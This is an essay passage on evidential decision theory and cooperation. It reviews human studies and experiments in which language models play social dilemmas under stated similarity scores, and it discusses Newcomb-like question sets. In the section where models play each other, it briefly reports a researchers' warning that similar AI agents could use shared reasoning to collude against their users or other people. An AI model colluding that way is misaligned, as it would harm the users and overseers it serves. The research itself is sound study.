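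People expect others to choose as they do. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, Communication, and Assumptions About Other People's Behavior in a Commons Dilemma Situation*, found that cooperators predicted more cooperation from the other players than defectors did. This doesn't show whether the choice or the prediction came first. A player may decide to cooperate and infer that others will too, or she may expect others to cooperate and want to repay them. She may also choose for some other reason and then use a convenient prediction to justify her choice. She treats her own choice as evidence only in the first case, and the inference can be a reason for her choice only if she makes it before choosing.

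In *Friend or Foe*, Ilan Fischer (2009) based a theory of cooperation on perceived similarity. In his model, a player estimates the probability s that her opponent will choose as she does, whichever act she chooses. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), so she should cooperate if s exceeds 3/4. This is the familiar threshold of d = 1/2, because d = 2s − 1 when the opponent is equally likely to match either act. Fischer reported that the model predicted people's choices when he varied the payoffs and how similar the players seemed.

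Perceived similarity can also affect people for reasons that such formulas leave out. Kundu and colleagues mention a finding that people are more helpful to a stranger who seems to share their birthday. A shared birthday is almost no evidence of how someone will choose, but it may make people like the stranger more, which would increase the weight they give to her welfare without changing d.

### Telling language models how similar they are

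Experimenters can tell a language model a similarity score, ask for a decision, and then repeat the question with only the score changed. They can also instruct the model to maximise its own points, which reduces the influence of generosity, though the model may not obey.

Most recent models defect when they have no information about how similar they are to the other players. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in several one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not the models reasoned at length before answering. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that their six models averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

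Kundu and colleagues tested nine models with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to the model's own. They explained to the model that "decision-making" meant how the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten trials at each step.

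| Model | What happened as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
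| GPT-4o | Mixed the two acts at every score and cooperated slightly more at high ones |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. This roughly matches evidential reasoning, under which a model would switch to cooperating at 50% if it expects the other agent to defect whenever that agent doesn't copy the model's choice, and at 75% if it treats the score as Fischer's s. Kundu and colleagues first tried a shorter prompt that told the model only that it was X% similar to its opponent, but they dropped it because models interpreted it in at least three incompatible ways, including as similarity of style or values.

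Changing the payoffs gives a better test. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves the threshold for d unchanged, and it had no real effect on the models' choices. When Kundu and colleagues raised the gift to the other player, which lowered the threshold to 1/5 and then 1/10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Merely associating the word "similar" with being nice would not explain why the models responded so differently to these two changes. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the calculation. At the highest setting, it defected below 50% and cooperated above 50%.

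Other results fit the calculation less well. In a public goods game with three players, the threshold for d was again 1/2, yet DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Kundu and colleagues note that if each of the other two players follows along with 50% probability, both do so only 25% of the time. If the models reasoned from that 25%, they made a mistake, because each contribution adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the others do. A player's expected gain therefore depends on the average number of contributors, not on the chance that both of the others contribute.

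The wording mattered too. Kundu and colleagues restated each similarity score as a difference, so "80% similar" became "20% different". Gemini's choices hardly changed, but Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some trials when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but gave no number. In the game of chicken, where a crash is the worst outcome, Gemma always went straight at a similarity score of 0%. One rationale is that a completely different driver will do the opposite and swerve, which treats 0% as perfect negative correlation. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, most models treated 0% as independence.

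### The reasons that models give

Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to check the reasoning that models wrote before choosing for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score, while the combined welfare of both players rarely came up. The argument that both players would make the same decision because their situations were alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of passages. The models therefore justified cooperation as a way to serve their own interests. This agrees with how they responded to payoffs, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer.

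GPT-5.4 mini used the dominance argument even at 100%. It wrote that defecting is better whichever move the other player makes, and that both players will defect because they reason the same way. It accepted the correlation but treated it as irrelevant, as a causal theorist would.

Claude Haiku switched between the two ways of reasoning. In one trial at 80%, it compared an expected 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, the values in Fischer's model at s = 0.8, and chose to cooperate. In another trial at the same score, it concluded that two rational players would both see that defecting is dominant. At 100%, it argued that an identical reasoner would also find defecting dominant, so both would defect. The odd peak at 80% may arise because a score below 100% leads the model to calculate with probabilities, while a score of 100% leads it to think that the other player will agree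 with whatever is rational. If the model already takes defecting to be rational, greater similarity only makes it more confident that the other player will defect.

Near the threshold, small differences in reasoning can change the decision. In two trials at a score of 50%, Kimi found that the options were equally good. It cooperated in one trial because that made mutual cooperation possible, and defected in the other because defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong.

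### When the score means nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do in this game. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told five models where the score came from. Some sources were plausibly relevant, such as answers to Newcomb-like problems or choices in the same experiment. Others were personality tests, moral dilemmas or exam questions. In two control conditions, the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each agent.

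The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores even when the scores were based on random rolls or tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. Two agents whose coins match are no more likely to make the same choice than any other two, so d is unaffected. EDT and FDT therefore give no more reason to cooperate here than CDT does. A model that cooperates anyway is responding to the similarity label, perhaps as people respond to a shared birthday.

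This weakens the evidence from the main experiment, at least for Gemini. Its choices closely followed the evidential calculation once it had a number, regardless of whether the number belonged in the calculation. Claude Haiku's behaviour is even harder to interpret. When the prompt named any source for the score, the dip above 80% disappeared, and Haiku cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards.

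Models were also poor judges of their own similarity to others. Kundu and colleagues ran five models on sets of 150 questions and calculated how often each pair gave the same answers. Then they showed each model another model's answers and reasoning and asked how similar the two were. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers often differed, yet the models rated one another as highly similar. They gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers, so reading another model's reasoning seems to make it look more similar to them even when their answers differ.

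When the models then played each other, these scores affected their payoffs. Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1, and mutual cooperation gives each 2. The average payoff was 1.02 with scores based on actual agreement on the exam, 1.62 with the models' own ratings, and 1.73 with scores based on agreement about moral questions. Kundu and colleagues estimate that similarity scores can do about as well as some established ways of supporting cooperation, such as letting a third party choose for the players. They also warn that similar agents could use the same reasoning to collude against their users or other people.

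### Is it identity or correlation?

Long and Teplica (2025) found in *The AI in the Mirror* that models changed their contributions in a repeated public goods game when told they were playing against themselves. The models may have inferred that the other player would make the same choice, but a model might also cooperate with a copy of itself out of something like loyalty.

Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the two explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, and in controlled experiments they varied whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choice was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. What seemed to be self-recognition was therefore a response to expected correlation,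 which is d in the twin dilemma, and the models didn't give extra weight to a copy's welfare.

Za and colleagues told the models whether the choices would match, so their result doesn't show that models can determine this without being told. They also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, apparently because the word suggests dominance to some models and, to others, the reasoning that leads two similar players to the better outcome.

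Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, observed 276 pairs of models in eight games. Pairs whose models represent information more similarly cooperated significantly more, even after allowing for differences in performance. But this result doesn't require either model to reason about similarity. Two cooperative models from one developer would produce the same pattern if each cooperated with everyone.

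Models from different developers cooperate at very different rates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 38 games, some of them repeated, and reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of games with a known end. The threat of punishment can't explain this, because no later round remained in which to punish them. They may have expected the other player's choice to correlate with their own, or they may have a general disposition to cooperate. The experiment didn't vary how similar the players were, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Google's newest models always defected once punishment became impossible, as patient causal reasoners would.

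### Inferring similarity from past play

Outside the laboratory, agents aren't given a reliable score of how similar they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of earlier play and left them to infer how alike they were. The record showed either the two agents' whole history with each other or how each had played against the same third parties. Agents that planned ahead settled consistently on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with the theory of embedded agents, whose own deliberation is evidence of what a similar partner will do.

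The records of play against third parties are the more informative of the two. Agents with a shared history may cooperate to repay each other or to keep a profitable relationship going. Agents who have only met the same third parties have nothing to repay. A selfish causal reasoner would still defect against such a partner in a single game, however well the partner had treated others.

Unlike a score, a record lets an agent see whether the similarity concerns the kind of choice it now faces. But a record can also weaken the correlation it reveals, as the postal worker's forecasts did in Hofstadter's game. If the partner has cooperated in all of 50 similar situations, the agent may be nearly certain that the partner will cooperate again, whatever the agent does. Kundu and colleagues showed their models only a number, partly to keep them from predicting the partner directly. An embedded agent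 avoids this problem only to the extent that it still treats its own unexpected defection as a sign that the partner would defect too.

### What models answer in Newcomb-like problems

*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues, asks models about such problems directly. Some questions test capability, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and decision theorists agree on the answers. Others test attitudes on which decision theorists disagree, such as whether to take one box. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give answers more favourable to EDT on the attitude questions.

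Anthropic found the same association when it ran the questions on its own models for the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, a commentary on the results, reports that the points lie almost on a straight line. However, it also reports that Claude Mythos, a more capable model, scored close to the maximum for capability but was far from giving the evidential answer to every question about attitudes, and that Opus 4.7 said it did not endorse EDT when asked directly.

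One explanation is that the models are moving towards FDT. The questions can hardly test this, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of them. The set contains very few problems like the smoking lesion, since many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends abstaining from smoking in realistic versions. It also contains only a few problems on which ordinary EDT and updateless theories disagree, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and the counterfactual mugging.

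Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't consistently give the evidential answer. She set aside 16 that also measure something else. In one of these, an assistant notices that a program will train an AI agent to behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a causal answer but may only reflect its view of an assistant's duties. Of the other 17 questions, she thinks EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer on 13. Updateless theories and FDT differ from ordinary EDT on only two.

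Most of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT were also departures from FDT, which suggests it wasn't following FDT. One of the 13 was on a disguised smoking lesion problem, where EDT with the tickle defence and FDT both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining. Opus 4.7 seems to favour evidential answers but not to apply any one theory consistently. Oesterheld and Cooper's team plans to add more questions on updatelessness. These would test whether models give weight to branches that didn't happen, separately from how they treat correlation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, lists no decision-theory evaluation.

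### From what agents do to what they should do

These experiments show that many people and several language models choose differently when they have reason to expect a matching choice. Some of the models also change their choices by roughly as much as EDT recommends. These results don't support EDT as a theory of rational choice. People also cooperated with a robot that they knew would not be generous to them, when δ was too low for cooperation to benefit them, and their behavior doesn't show that cooperating was rational.

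The link between capability and evidential answers is weaker evidence for those answers than it may seem, because the capability in question is mostly skill at working out what each theory recommends, and a person can have that skill and hold either view. Lewis had it, and he took both boxes. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. The models' agreement with one another is also weaker evidence than it seems. They learned from overlapping texts and went through similar training, so a dozen models that favour one box provide much less evidence than a dozen independent judgements would. Their attitudes may also change with the next round of training. Over four generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

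Models that act on similarity earn more when they meet each other, but that doesn't show that they should act on it either. A causal theorist will answer, as Lewis did, that each would have earned one point more by defecting. Kundu and colleagues accept that their similarity equilibrium presupposes some evidential reasoning, and they doubt they can settle the normative question.

Such experiments can supply the value of d, which an evidential theorist needs to work out what to do. GPT-5.4 mini defected in every trial of the prisoner's dilemma, whatever its similarity score. An agent that knows this and plays against the model should set d = 0, even if the two agree on 90% of moral questions, and should therefore defect under EDT as well as CDT.
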